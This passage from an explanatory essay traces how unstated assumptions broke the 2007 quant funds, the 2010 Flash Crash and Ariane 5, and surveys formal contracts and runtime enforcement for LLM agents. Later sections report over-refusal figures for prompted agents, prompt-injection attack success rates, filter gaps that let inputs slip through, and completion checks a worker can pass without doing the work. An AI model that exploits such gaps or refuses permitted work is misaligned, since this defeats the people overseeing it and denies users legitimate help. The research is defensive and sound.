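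Leverage then spreads the selling. The fund with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions loses $1.16 million in Tuesday's fall, which leaves it with $23.84 million of capital. To get back to 8:1, it must reduce its positions to about $191 million, so it closes roughly $9 million of them, or eight dollars for each dollar lost. Its trades move prices further in the same direction, so other funds lose more and close positions as well. Closing positions is prudent for each manager, but it makes the loss worse when they all do it.

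Several observations support this account. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad news about shares in general cannot explain the first two days. Losses were heaviest among medium-sized companies. Quant funds had good reason to concentrate there, because their strategies earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. The rebound on Friday also fits, since prices moved only by forced selling should recover once the selling stops. If the strategies had stopped working for a more basic reason, prices would have had no obvious reason to recover.

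Under this hypothesis, the models could have been good at choosing shares and still have lost money. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. If a large fund suddenly abandons this strategy, everyone else who follows it loses money, even though the numbers carry no information about the companies. A developer could therefore find no fault in any of a model's predictions and still miss the risk that comes from other people using it.

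Many funds held the same positions without copying one another because they had trained their models on the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk. When Russia defaulted in August 1998 and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse, the simulated strategy was barely affected. A manager could have taken this as evidence that trouble in bond markets did not spread to market-neutral share trading. By 2007, however, more money was invested in such strategies, the funds had probably borrowed more, and more firms traded both bonds and shares.

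In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that funds had been closing positions since July. A short wave of selling on 1 August began at about 10:45 a.m. and ended by 11:30, and a longer one on 6 August lasted from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. Trading had also become much more expensive. They estimated that a $5,000 order on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 order had on 2 July.

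Khandani and Lo also simulated a version of the strategy that traded every five minutes, to represent firms that profit by buying from hurried sellers and selling to hurried buyers. It lost money on 6 and 7 August, and on the 8th it lost more than ten times as much as on either of those days. They infer that some of these firms saw the first losses, realised that much more selling was coming, and withdrew. Unlike the exchange's official market makers, hedge funds doing this work had no duty to keep trading. A fund that relied on a liquid market was therefore relying partly on other hedge funds, which could withdraw for the same reasons it wanted to sell.

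The evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records and tested simple strategies that may not represent the more complicated ones in use. They could not establish who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale. Several managers may instead have decided independently to reduce their risk, without realising how many others held the same positions. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew the answer, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood what was happening.

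The assumption was hard to find in advance. A fund knew its own holdings and could measure how far its own orders moved prices, but it could not learn from either how much money followed similar models. Khandani and Lo call the resulting risk "endogenous", meaning the traders' own behaviour produces it. Past volatility is a poor measure of this risk, because a popular strategy can make prices calmer for years before everyone tries to leave it. That calm may encourage managers to borrow more. Even if they all agreed to borrow less, each would have an incentive to break the agreement to earn more than competitors.

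### How trading volume misled a selling program

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Most accounts begin with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 then worth about $50,000. A joint report by the SEC and the CFTC describes how one automated program sold these contracts. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the main findings.

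Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini had fallen by 55% since the early morning. At 2:32, a mutual-fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. Some months earlier, the same group had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar-sized sale, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

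The rule used volume as a sign of liquidity, on the assumption that heavy trading means many people are willing to buy. That is roughly right on a normal day, and it lets a large seller remain a modest part of the market. But volume includes every trade, even those in which the buyer doesn't intend to keep the contracts.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly passing them around the market. The selling program responded to the higher volume by sending its orders faster.

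A simplified model shows how this can feed on itself. Let V(t) be the volume in minute t, B the volume that would occur without the program, and m the number of times each contract it sells changes hands during the next minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

V(t+1) = B + 0.09 · m · V(t)

If m stays below about 11, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m), a formula that does not include the number of contracts anyone wants to keep. Suppose B is 20,000 contracts. If each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, m is 1, volume settles at about 22,000, and the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at about 43,500 and the program sells about 3,900 a minute. If m is above about 11, volume never settles and the program keeps selling faster.

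The real market came to resemble the extreme case. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200. Under its rule, the program would have been justified in selling another 2,430 contracts over the next minute based on that volume. Meanwhile, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

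At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and when trading resumed more of them wanted to buy. The selling program still followed the rule that had done so much harm when there were few buyers, but it did little harm now that they had returned. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was rising quickly.

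### When every program stops to check

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. This precaution is sensible when one firm pauses alone, because its absence hardly affects the market. On 6 May many firms paused together, and some shares soon had almost no buyers.

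Customers' orders to sell at any available price now traded against "stub quotes". Market makers posted these quotes far from the market price to meet a duty to always offer one, and did not expect anyone to accept them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, whose prices were at least 60% away from the securities' prices at 2:40. According to the joint report, firms stayed out of the market partly because they feared such cancellations. A firm that bought from one customer and sold to another could end up with an unwanted position if the exchange cancelled only one of the trades.

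The exchange remedied the first collapse by pausing everyone at once, but firms that paused on their own helped cause the second by removing buyers while others were still selling. Regulators later introduced a pause for individual shares, which stopped all trading in a share for five minutes after its price changed by 10% within five minutes. A fallback that switches an agent off may protect its owner, but its designers should ask what happens if similar agents switch off at the same time.

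### The dispute over the cause

Few people who studied the crash attribute it to the selling program alone. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said the day after the report came out that there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). CME, which runs the E-mini market, defended the seller in a statement, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

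This defence uses the same measure that misled the program. A better comparison is with the number of contracts other traders were prepared to hold. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses data that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. The later journal version reports that high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. In the minutes before the pause, longer-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers had bought. The intermediaries could absorb at most a fifth of these extra contracts, and most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares elsewhere at the same time.

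The study also found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The relation between their holdings and price changes stayed the same while the price fell. Anyone who assumed that they would keep trading as usual was right, but they usually sold a few minutes after buying, so it would have been wrong to assume that they could absorb a very large sale. In a 2014 revision of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants when few buyers remained.

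Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets in their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. Normally, if heavy selling makes the E-mini cheap compared with the shares in the index, other traders buy the future and sell the shares, so the seller reaches buyers in both markets. If those traders stop, as currency traders did when the Swiss franc's floor ended, the seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. Menkveld (2017) suggests watching price differences between connected markets, because an unusual gap may show that the link has weakened before a crash. The paper describes its evidence as suggestive.

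Another explanation appeared in 2015, when British police arrested the trader Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. The authorities alleged that Sarao had placed large orders to sell E-mini contracts that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, alleged that this "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish how much his orders had contributed to the crash. Eric Aldrich and Greg Laughlin examined the trades with a Stanford colleague and concluded that Sarao was most likely not responsible, as UC Santa Cruz (2016) reported. They found that the data were consistent with the regulators' account, in which a large order arrived in an already fragile market.

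Someone designing a selling program does not need to settle much of this dispute. A program that considered only volume could not detect that buyers were missing, whether the cause was Greek debt, spoofing or a broken link between markets. A limit on price, or on order size relative to waiting buy orders, would have slowed it down in each case. Waiting orders are an imperfect guide, though, because spoofers can add false ones and traders can cancel theirs within a fraction of a second.

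### A hedge that the exchange can close

The rules of a crypto exchange can make a careful agent bear other traders' losses. The main product on these exchanges is the perpetual future, a bet on a token's price with no expiry date. Each bet that the price will rise is matched by a bet that it will fall, and the exchange pays the winners with the losers' money.

Suppose a buyer and a seller open a position at $100 and the buyer deposits $10 as security. If the price falls to $80, the exchange owes the seller $20, but the buyer's deposit covers only $10. Exchanges try to prevent this by closing the buyer's position before the deposit runs out, and they keep an insurance fund for small shortfalls. When prices fall very fast and thousands of buyers can't cover their losses at once, nobody may want to take over their positions, and the fund may be too small.

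The last resort is auto-deleveraging. In a common design, the exchange closes the seller's profitable position at $90, the price at which the buyer's deposit ran out. The seller receives $10 instead of $20 and no longer has a position. The exchange stays solvent because it owes the seller less.

An exchange ranks profitable positions in a queue to decide which to close first. A typical score multiplies a position's percentage profit by its leverage. With a profit of 20%, a trader at ten times leverage scores 2 and a trader at twice leverage scores 0.4, so the exchange closes the first trader's position before the second's. An agent cannot tell from its own account whether the exchange will close its position, because that depends on how large the shortfall is and how many others are ahead in the queue.

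This happened on a large scale on 10 October 2025, when token prices collapsed after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within about a day, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, a record at the time. Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures, was among those that resorted to auto-deleveraging.

The traders most at risk of an unpleasant surprise were those who thought they had no exposure to prices. An agent might own 1,000 tokens, bought at $100 each, and have sold perpetual futures on another 1,000 at the same price. While both positions stay open, a gain on one cancels a loss on the other. If the price falls to $80, the tokens lose $20,000. If the exchange then closes the futures at $90, they bring in only $10,000, so the agent has lost $10,000 on a position it regarded as riskless. It also still owns the tokens,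 which are now unhedged, so it would lose another $20,000 if the price fell to $60, or gain if the price recovered.

The agent's world model may have correctly predicted the direction of the price and how the two positions would move, but it left out the exchange's right to close one of them. The exchange uses that right when prices have moved sharply and the hedge is most valuable. An agent that records its hedge once and never checks it again may also keep trading as though it were still protected.

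An agent that notices the missing hedge may sell its tokens to get rid of the risk, which can make the situation worse. If many agents had the same arrangement, they would all sell into a market already short of buyers and push more leveraged buyers into default. To limit the danger, an agent can use less leverage on the hedge, which moves it back in the queue, or spread the hedge over several exchanges. It can also keep enough cash to survive for a while without a hedge.

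### Did crowding cause the losses of 2025 and 2026?

Systematic share-trading funds, which choose investments by fixed rules or models, had another difficult period in the summer of 2025 and further losses in 2026. Some observers blamed crowding, as in 2007, saying that too many funds held similar positions and hurt one another when they reduced them. The asset manager Acadian denies that crowding was the cause. Acadian is a systematic investor, so it knows these strategies well, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer because clients may accept a run of bad luck more readily than the idea that their fund's strategy has become too popular.

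Similar funds losing money at the same time does not prove crowding of the kind seen in 2007, which requires the funds' own trades to have moved prices. If the funds all bet against a group of weak companies and those shares rise because other investors have become more optimistic, the funds will lose money together even if none of them trades.

A sudden loss and an equally sudden recovery, with little happening elsewhere, would suggest forced selling. The losses in the summer of 2025 built up over weeks, so a repeat of the week in August 2007 is less likely, but crowding is still possible. Khandani and Lo concluded that funds had been closing positions gradually throughout July 2007, and they needed detailed trading records and more than a year to find the signs. The best evidence would be the funds' own holdings and trades, dated precisely enough to show whether the selling came before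 or after the losses.

Without waiting for that evidence, a fund can estimate how much of the market's normal trading its own positions represent, then repeat the calculation assuming that funds with five or ten times as much money hold the same shares and want to sell in the same three days. If the fund could not survive that sell-off, it depends on its competitors not selling when it does, whatever caused the losses of 2025 and 2026.

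## Writing assumptions down as contracts

A fund that can survive only if its competitors hold on to their shares can at least write that condition down. Programmers have had a notation for such conditions since 1969, when the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced one. Its usual modern form is

{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the token lender, P might be "the price falls by less than a fifth during the sale, and enough people are buying". C is the sale, and Q is "the lender has its $60 back". The triple can be correct even if P is false every day of the year, because it covers only the cases in which P is true.

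Bertrand Meyer developed this idea into a method called design by contract and built it into the programming language Eiffel. Whoever calls a routine must make sure its precondition holds, and the routine must then make sure its postcondition holds when it finishes. Both conditions are part of the code, so a compiler can turn them into runtime checks.

### The argument over Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after take-off, at a reported loss of half a billion dollars. A unit that tracked the rocket's motion tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion failed, the unit shut down and the rocket lost its guidance.

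The unit's software came from Ariane 4. Engineers had examined seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, having concluded that those values could not get too large to convert. For the horizontal bias this was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation served no purpose after take-off.

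Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the reuse of a component without a precise statement of what it needed. They wrote that an obscure part of a document mentioned the limit but the code did not, and they proposed adding a precondition:

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

They thought such a contract would probably have prevented the crash. The check might have caught the error in testing, although they doubted engineers would have left it on in flight, because processor time was short. Most of all, they expected reviewers to compare every call with its precondition and discover that Ariane 5 could exceed the limit.

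Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disputed nearly every step. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) pointed out that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applied to an integer, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before the check could have run. It also had no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

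Garlington also doubted that the team would have written the precondition, because they considered an overflow improbable. Reviewers would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to see that the precondition was false, and the companies had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. A check left on in flight would probably not have saved the rocket, because the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. Garlington preferred a test of the whole system. Simulations run with the real trajectory after the crash reproduced the failure.

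Jézéquel replied that the article had been "much less ambitious" than the critique supposed. The official inquiry gives some support to the article's main point. In a passage that Garlington quotes, the inquiry board criticised the specification for omitting the restrictions on the unit's use. It found that declaring them "would have served to identify any non-compliance with the trajectory of Ariane 5".

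Such a declaration has to be where the people choosing the component will look. Gillon objected in a forum exchange (Meyer and Gillon, 2000) that the engineers had reused a whole piece of equipment, not a software module. They could easily have missed a precondition inside one of its routines, but they would have been much less likely to overlook a limit stated in the unit's specification.

### What a component owes when its assumption fails

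Hoare's triples suit a routine that starts and finishes. A price feed or trading agent keeps running and exchanging information with its surroundings, so its contract has to cover whole histories. *Contracts for System Design* (2018), a survey by Albert Benveniste and co-authors, sets out the standard theory. It uses the word "behaviour" for one complete history of the relevant quantities, such as every price and every order in a day.

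An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and G is the set in which the component does what it promises. A component M complies if

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of behaviours that M can produce and ¬A is everything outside A. In other words, whenever the surroundings do their part, M must keep its promise.

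Outside A, the contract permits anything. Suppose a broker's software assumes that the oil price is never negative. If the price goes negative, the software can sell the wrong positions or delete its records and still comply. This assigns responsibility sensibly, since no developer can promise results in every possible world, but it doesn't protect customers when A fails. It also lets a developer comply more easily by writing a narrower A. If A contains no behaviours, every component complies, but no surroundings can satisfy the contract.

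Two rules let developers replace and combine components by looking only at their contracts. To keep the formulas short, let G include every behaviour outside A from the start, which does not change which components comply. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

A replacement must therefore work wherever the original did and guarantee at least as much. For example, one version of the lending program sells when the deposit falls to $90 instead of $75. It can recover its $60 even if the price drops by a third during the sale, whereas the original could tolerate a drop of only a fifth. Because the new version assumes less and guarantees the same, it can safely replace the original as far as this contract is concerned.

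When two components work together, their joint contract is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair provides both components' guarantees. It assumes only what the components still need from their surroundings when each meets its guarantees to the other. The final term covers behaviours in which at least one component violates its own guarantees, a failure not caused by the surroundings.

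### A feed and a credit system that both comply

The composition rule can reveal an assumption that appears in neither component's contract. The following two components are a simplified version of the software that failed at Interactive Brokers. Let p be the latest traded price of oil and q the latest price the feed has forwarded.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Nothing | It passes on every price of zero or more and discards the rest as errors |
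| Credit system | q = p at all times | It sells a customer's position as soon as the account is worth less than $3,000 |

A customer with $10,000 buys a contract on 1,000 barrels at $5, and the price then falls.

| Traded price (p) | Latest price from the feed (q) | Actual value of the account | Value according to the credit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
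| −$3.00 | $0.50 | $2,000 | $5,500 |
| −$37.63 | $0.50 | −$32,630 | $5,500 |

The credit system should have sold at −$3, when the customer still had $2,000. It did nothing, and the customer ended up owing $32,630. The feed satisfied its contract by discarding the negative prices. The credit system also satisfied its contract, because its assumption was false and the contract therefore allowed any behavior. Testing either component against its own contract would have found no fault.

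Now compose the two. The feed assumes nothing, so A₁ ∩ A₂ is just the credit system's assumption, q = p. The credit system can break its promise only when q = p, so that possibility adds nothing new. What remains is

A = (q = p at all times) ∪ (the feed breaks its guarantee)

So as long as the feed works as promised, the pair needs q to equal p at all times. But the feed never passes on a negative price, so q can equal p only while p is zero or more. The pair therefore assumes that oil never trades below zero, although neither contract includes this assumption.

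The firm sees the clash when it compares this result with the market it has to operate in. If the exchange allows negative prices, the firm needs a contract whose A includes them. The pair's contract does not refine that one, because the pair works in fewer circumstances than the firm requires.

Passing on every price would fix the credit system but could break other programs. The new feed does not refine the old one, because it no longer guarantees that q is zero or more. An option-pricing program that takes the logarithm of q may have relied on that guarantee without anyone noticing. The firm could have the feed mark negative prices instead of dropping them, and require each program that receives them to declare whether it can use them.

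Composition works here because both contracts use the same precisely defined quantities. If the feed's developers had promised "valid prices" and the credit team had assumed "valid prices", composing the contracts would have revealed no problem, even though the developers meant plausible prices and the credit team meant every price at which people traded.

### Checking contracts during an agent's session

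A language-model agent can take different steps to the same goal each time, so a contract for it usually concerns the order and content of its actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

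ContrAgent's contracts use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A refund policy might require that the agent make no refund until somebody has approved it, and that no refund exceed $42. ContrAgent converts each contract into small state machines that update with every event. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50, the state machine for the guarantee reaches a state from which no later action could satisfy the guarantee, and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money is sent.

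Other obligations stay open longer. If the contract requires a confirmation after every refund, an agent that has not sent one can still do so until the session ends, so ContrAgent can establish a violation only then. At that point, it reminds the agent of anything outstanding.

ContrAgent distinguishes a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, so an operator can tell whether the surroundings or the agent failed. In theory, an agent may do anything once its assumption is false. ContrAgent is stricter during a live session: it also blocks events that permanently violate an assumption, and it can withhold a tool's result from the agent for the same reason. But it can check only what appears in messages, tool calls, permissions and results. For example, it could check that a price service returned a number, but not that anybody was trading at that price.

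Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven domains, from banking to university administration. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The written procedure allowed some tasks and prohibited others.

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
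| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With the procedure in its prompt, the agent refused many tasks it should have completed. The difference between prompting and enforcement was larger with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate on allowed tasks fell to 68%, because contracts block bad actions without making the agent more competent.

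Another test used recorded attacks with instructions hidden in text that the agent would read. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% and interfered with almost no legitimate tasks. Its rules relied on the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate for each task. A company would have to supply that information itself. A version with rules learned from the attacks reached 0.79%, but it was tested on those same attacks, so that figure is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones.

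Written rules also differ greatly in importance. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, ContrAgent found no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. In nearly all of its successful conversations, Claude broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it succeeded and complied in all four attempts on between 19% and 59% of tasks, depending on the domain.

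These experiments test whether agents follow procedures that still make sense, but not what happens when the world changes and a procedure becomes harmful. An agent could follow every rule about approvals and refund limits while relying on a price that no longer exists.

### What 40 agent programs actually check

Developers of popular agents have written thousands of checks, but the checks often fail to cover what the program needs. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 40 open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code. They found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. An ordinary routine does what its code specifies, but a model's reply can vary between runs, so the surrounding program has to enforce the contract with conditions before the call, in the prompt and after the reply.

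Weng and colleagues classify each condition by how firmly the program enforces it. Suppose a trading agent must never order more than 100 contracts:

- **Prompt-only:** the developer tells the model about the limit and hopes that it complies.
- **Code-checked:** the program reads each order and rejects any that is too large.
- **Capability-bound:** the agent has no means of placing a larger order, for example because the only tool it has cannot send one.

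A condition stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. A condition checked in code fails only if the check has a bug, and one enforced by limiting the agent's capabilities does not fail.

Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which ones the developers forgot. The researchers had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call but not how the program handled it. Another agent, which never saw the code, used the description to derive the conditions that the call needed. A separate agent extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and comparing the two lists revealed the gaps. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results at each step.

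The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions. Only 15% of the conditions had no counterpart in the code. The most common problem, at 39%, was a check that covered some values or paths through the program but not others. In another 5%, the program allowed what the condition should have forbidden, and in 4% it checked too late or too weakly.

Only 5.3% of call sites met their whole expected contract, although 82% had code that checked something both before and after the call. Many programs checked a reply's format but not its content. STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and answer "Yes." or "No.". The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves it. In TradingAgents, the prompt for a stock-analysis agent says to choose at most eight indicators from an exact list of names, but the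 code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

Most gaps could not lead to a security problem, but Weng and colleagues identified 60 routes by which a missing or weak condition could, and triggered 38 of them. Small changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely closed 23 of the routes.

The expected contracts are reconstructions, and other researchers might have chosen somewhat different conditions. They mostly cover a model's inputs and permitted outputs, so a trading agent could meet all of them and still assume that its market will have buyers tomorrow.

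### Correct proofs about an incorrect model

The strictest way to enforce a contract is to require a mathematical proof before every action, as Ciliberto and colleagues do. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove for each tool call, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Leaving aside what the agent cannot see, it has to prove that

for every state s′: D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

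Here, s is the state before the call, D is a model of the states that may occur during the call, and C is the contract's set of conditions. The agent must show that these conditions hold in every state D allows, even if the agent is malicious or the outside service responds badly.

The model D must also include changes the agent does not cause. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a price that may move by at most a given amount per minute, which expresses the token lender's assumption in formal logic. Suppose a deposit is worth $78, the loan is $60, and the model allows the price to fall by at most a fifth during a call. The agent can then prove that the deposit will stay above $62 and cover the loan. If the price instead falls by 30%, the deposit is worth $54.60 and no longer covers the loan. The proof was correct for the model, but the model excluded a fall that large.

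Even if the model covers every recorded change, safety still depends on fidelity and adequacy. Let w be the actual state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the record s is a valid description of it. Fidelity requires ρ(w, s) to remain true throughout, and adequacy requires that

ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

In one of the paper's examples, a family hires a travel agency's agent and sets a €2,000 budget. Suppose the record contains €1,900 of bookings, and a hotel later adds a €150 fee. The recorded spending is within the budget, but the family has paid €2,050.

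Which condition failed depends on what the record was supposed to mean. If €1,900 was meant to be the most the hotels could charge, the record was false, so fidelity failed. If it was meant to be only the sum of the advertised prices, the record was accurate, but keeping that sum below €2,000 was not enough to protect the family, so adequacy failed. In the paper's contract, each booked amount is a cap on the charges, including fees. The family's protection then depends on the payment provider enforcing the cap, which the agent's proof cannot ensure.

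Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want the parties to record which assumptions remain and who is responsible for them. The record would be useful even without the proofs, because if the payment provider has accepted responsibility for the cap, the family knows whom to ask when its rules change.

### Assumptions that nobody thought of

A contract contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of, and disasters often come from assumptions that everybody took for granted. The engineers who considered an overflow improbable on Ariane 4 might not have written that assumption down in any notation. Xiao and colleagues found the same limit when they replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken the rules of the customer-service benchmark. ContrAgent caught 75.1% of them. Correcting every error in the most influential fact that the contracts used raised the figure only to 75.4%.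 The contracts did not cover the rules broken in almost all of the remaining violations.

A written check can also create false confidence. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied the checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work, and found 47 in their own catalogue that a worker could satisfy without doing what the check was for. The code had passed review and shipped. Some checks accepted the work when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing. Another was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for kinds of citation already in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

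The repaired checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work in the test collection. Bhardwaj and colleagues then damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, which accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. The perfect score showed only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage their developers had used to improve them.

The usual reply is that reviewers can at least challenge an assumption once it is explicit. Weng and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since an agent that never saw the code could name conditions that the programs' developers had missed. In the oil example, two written contracts were enough to derive an assumption that neither contained. Neither method requires one person to foresee everything, but both require somebody to describe precisely what each component is for or what it needs.

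Reviewers also need enough information to challenge an assumption. They can't test "prices are valid", but they can ask what happens if "the oil price is never below zero" turns out to be false. Even a precise limit would have been of little use to Ariane 5's reviewers if they had no trajectory to compare it with. They also had thousands of other potential problems to consider, so a long list of trivial assumptions might have hidden the one that mattered.

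Contracts already in place may help a firm most when the world is about to change. If every component at Interactive Brokers had listed the prices it could handle, staff could have responded to the exchange's notice of 3 April 2020 simply by finding every contract that excluded negative prices. They might have found even the margin cap, but only if its developer had noticed while writing it that an ordinary-looking calculation of a futures contract's full value relied on the price staying positive.

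## Deriving assumptions that nobody wrote down

A developer who never noticed the assumption behind the margin cap at Interactive Brokers could still have calculated it from the code. Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) gives the method. With Hoare's triples, somebody has to propose a precondition and then check that it is sufficient, whereas Dijkstra showed how to compute one. The weakest precondition, wp(S, R), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that program S will finish with R true.

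The calculation works backwards from R, the wanted result. For an assignment such as m := x, it replaces m with x in R. For example, m will be at least 5 after the assignment exactly when x is at least 5 before it. For two statements in a row, the calculation finds the condition for the later one, then uses that condition as the wanted result of the earlier one. For a choice between branches, at least one branch must be able to run, and every branch that can run must produce R.

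### The margin rule, worked backwards

Let p be the oil price per barrel and m the margin. A contract covers 1,000 barrels, according to ICE's *WTI Crude Futures*. The capped rule then has two branches:

if 1,000p ≤ 8,462.50, then m := 1,000p

if 1,000p ≥ 8,462.50, then m := 8,462.50

Suppose the firm wants the margin to be at least its own requirement, so R is m ≥ 8,462.50. Substituting into the lower branch gives 8,462.50 ≥ 8,462.50, which is always true. Substituting into the upper branch gives 1,000p ≥ 8,462.50, but that branch runs only when 1,000p is no more than 8,462.50, so it succeeds only when the two are equal. Together:

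wp = (1,000p ≥ 8,462.50), or p ≥ 8.4625

The rule therefore assumes that oil costs at least about $8.46 a barrel. This threshold is more useful than a general warning about negative prices because it shows that the program starts to go wrong while the price is still positive.

A different goal brings out a different assumption. Suppose the firm wants the margin to cover whatever the buyer loses by settlement, and call the settlement price s. The loss is 1,000(p − s). The smaller of two numbers covers the loss only if both do, so the weakest precondition has two parts:

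8,462.50 ≥ 1,000(p − s), or p − s ≤ 8.4625

1,000p ≥ 1,000(p − s), or s ≥ 0

Any fixed margin of that size depends on the upper condition, which limits how far the price can fall. The lower condition comes entirely from the cap and disappears if the developer removes it. So the assumption that oil never settles below zero follows from a line of code that doesn't contain zero.

Somebody still has to state the right goal. If the goal R were "the firm never demands more than the contract is worth", the weakest precondition would be true at every price and the developer would learn nothing. Loops are also harder than branches because, as Dijkstra wrote, they require "the invention" of a relation that stays true on every pass. If a language model makes the decision, there is no readable rule to work back through, so the method covers only the code around the model.

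### What a component needs from its neighbours

Many of an agent's assumptions are about the order in which other parties act. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) built a tool that calculates such assumptions. The user supplies a model of a component's states and possible actions, and a property that the component must never violate.

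Suppose the token lender's program checks that a borrower's tokens are in the account and then sells them. The borrower can withdraw tokens at any time, and the program must never sell tokens it does not hold. The tool would proceed as follows:

1. It combines the program with the property and marks every violation as an error state.
2. It works backwards. If the program has passed its check and the tokens are gone, its next step is the sale. Nobody outside can prevent that, so this state counts as an error too.
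3. It rules out every outside action that leads to an error. What remains is the assumption that borrowers do not withdraw tokens between the check and the sale.

If the program can never reach an error, it needs no assumption. If even its starting state turns into an error, no surroundings can make it safe, and the fault lies in the program. In every other case the assumption is exact. Writing T for the component, P for the property, E for the surroundings and A for the assumption, Giannakopoulou and colleagues proved that

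E ⊨ A if and only if E and T together ⊨ P

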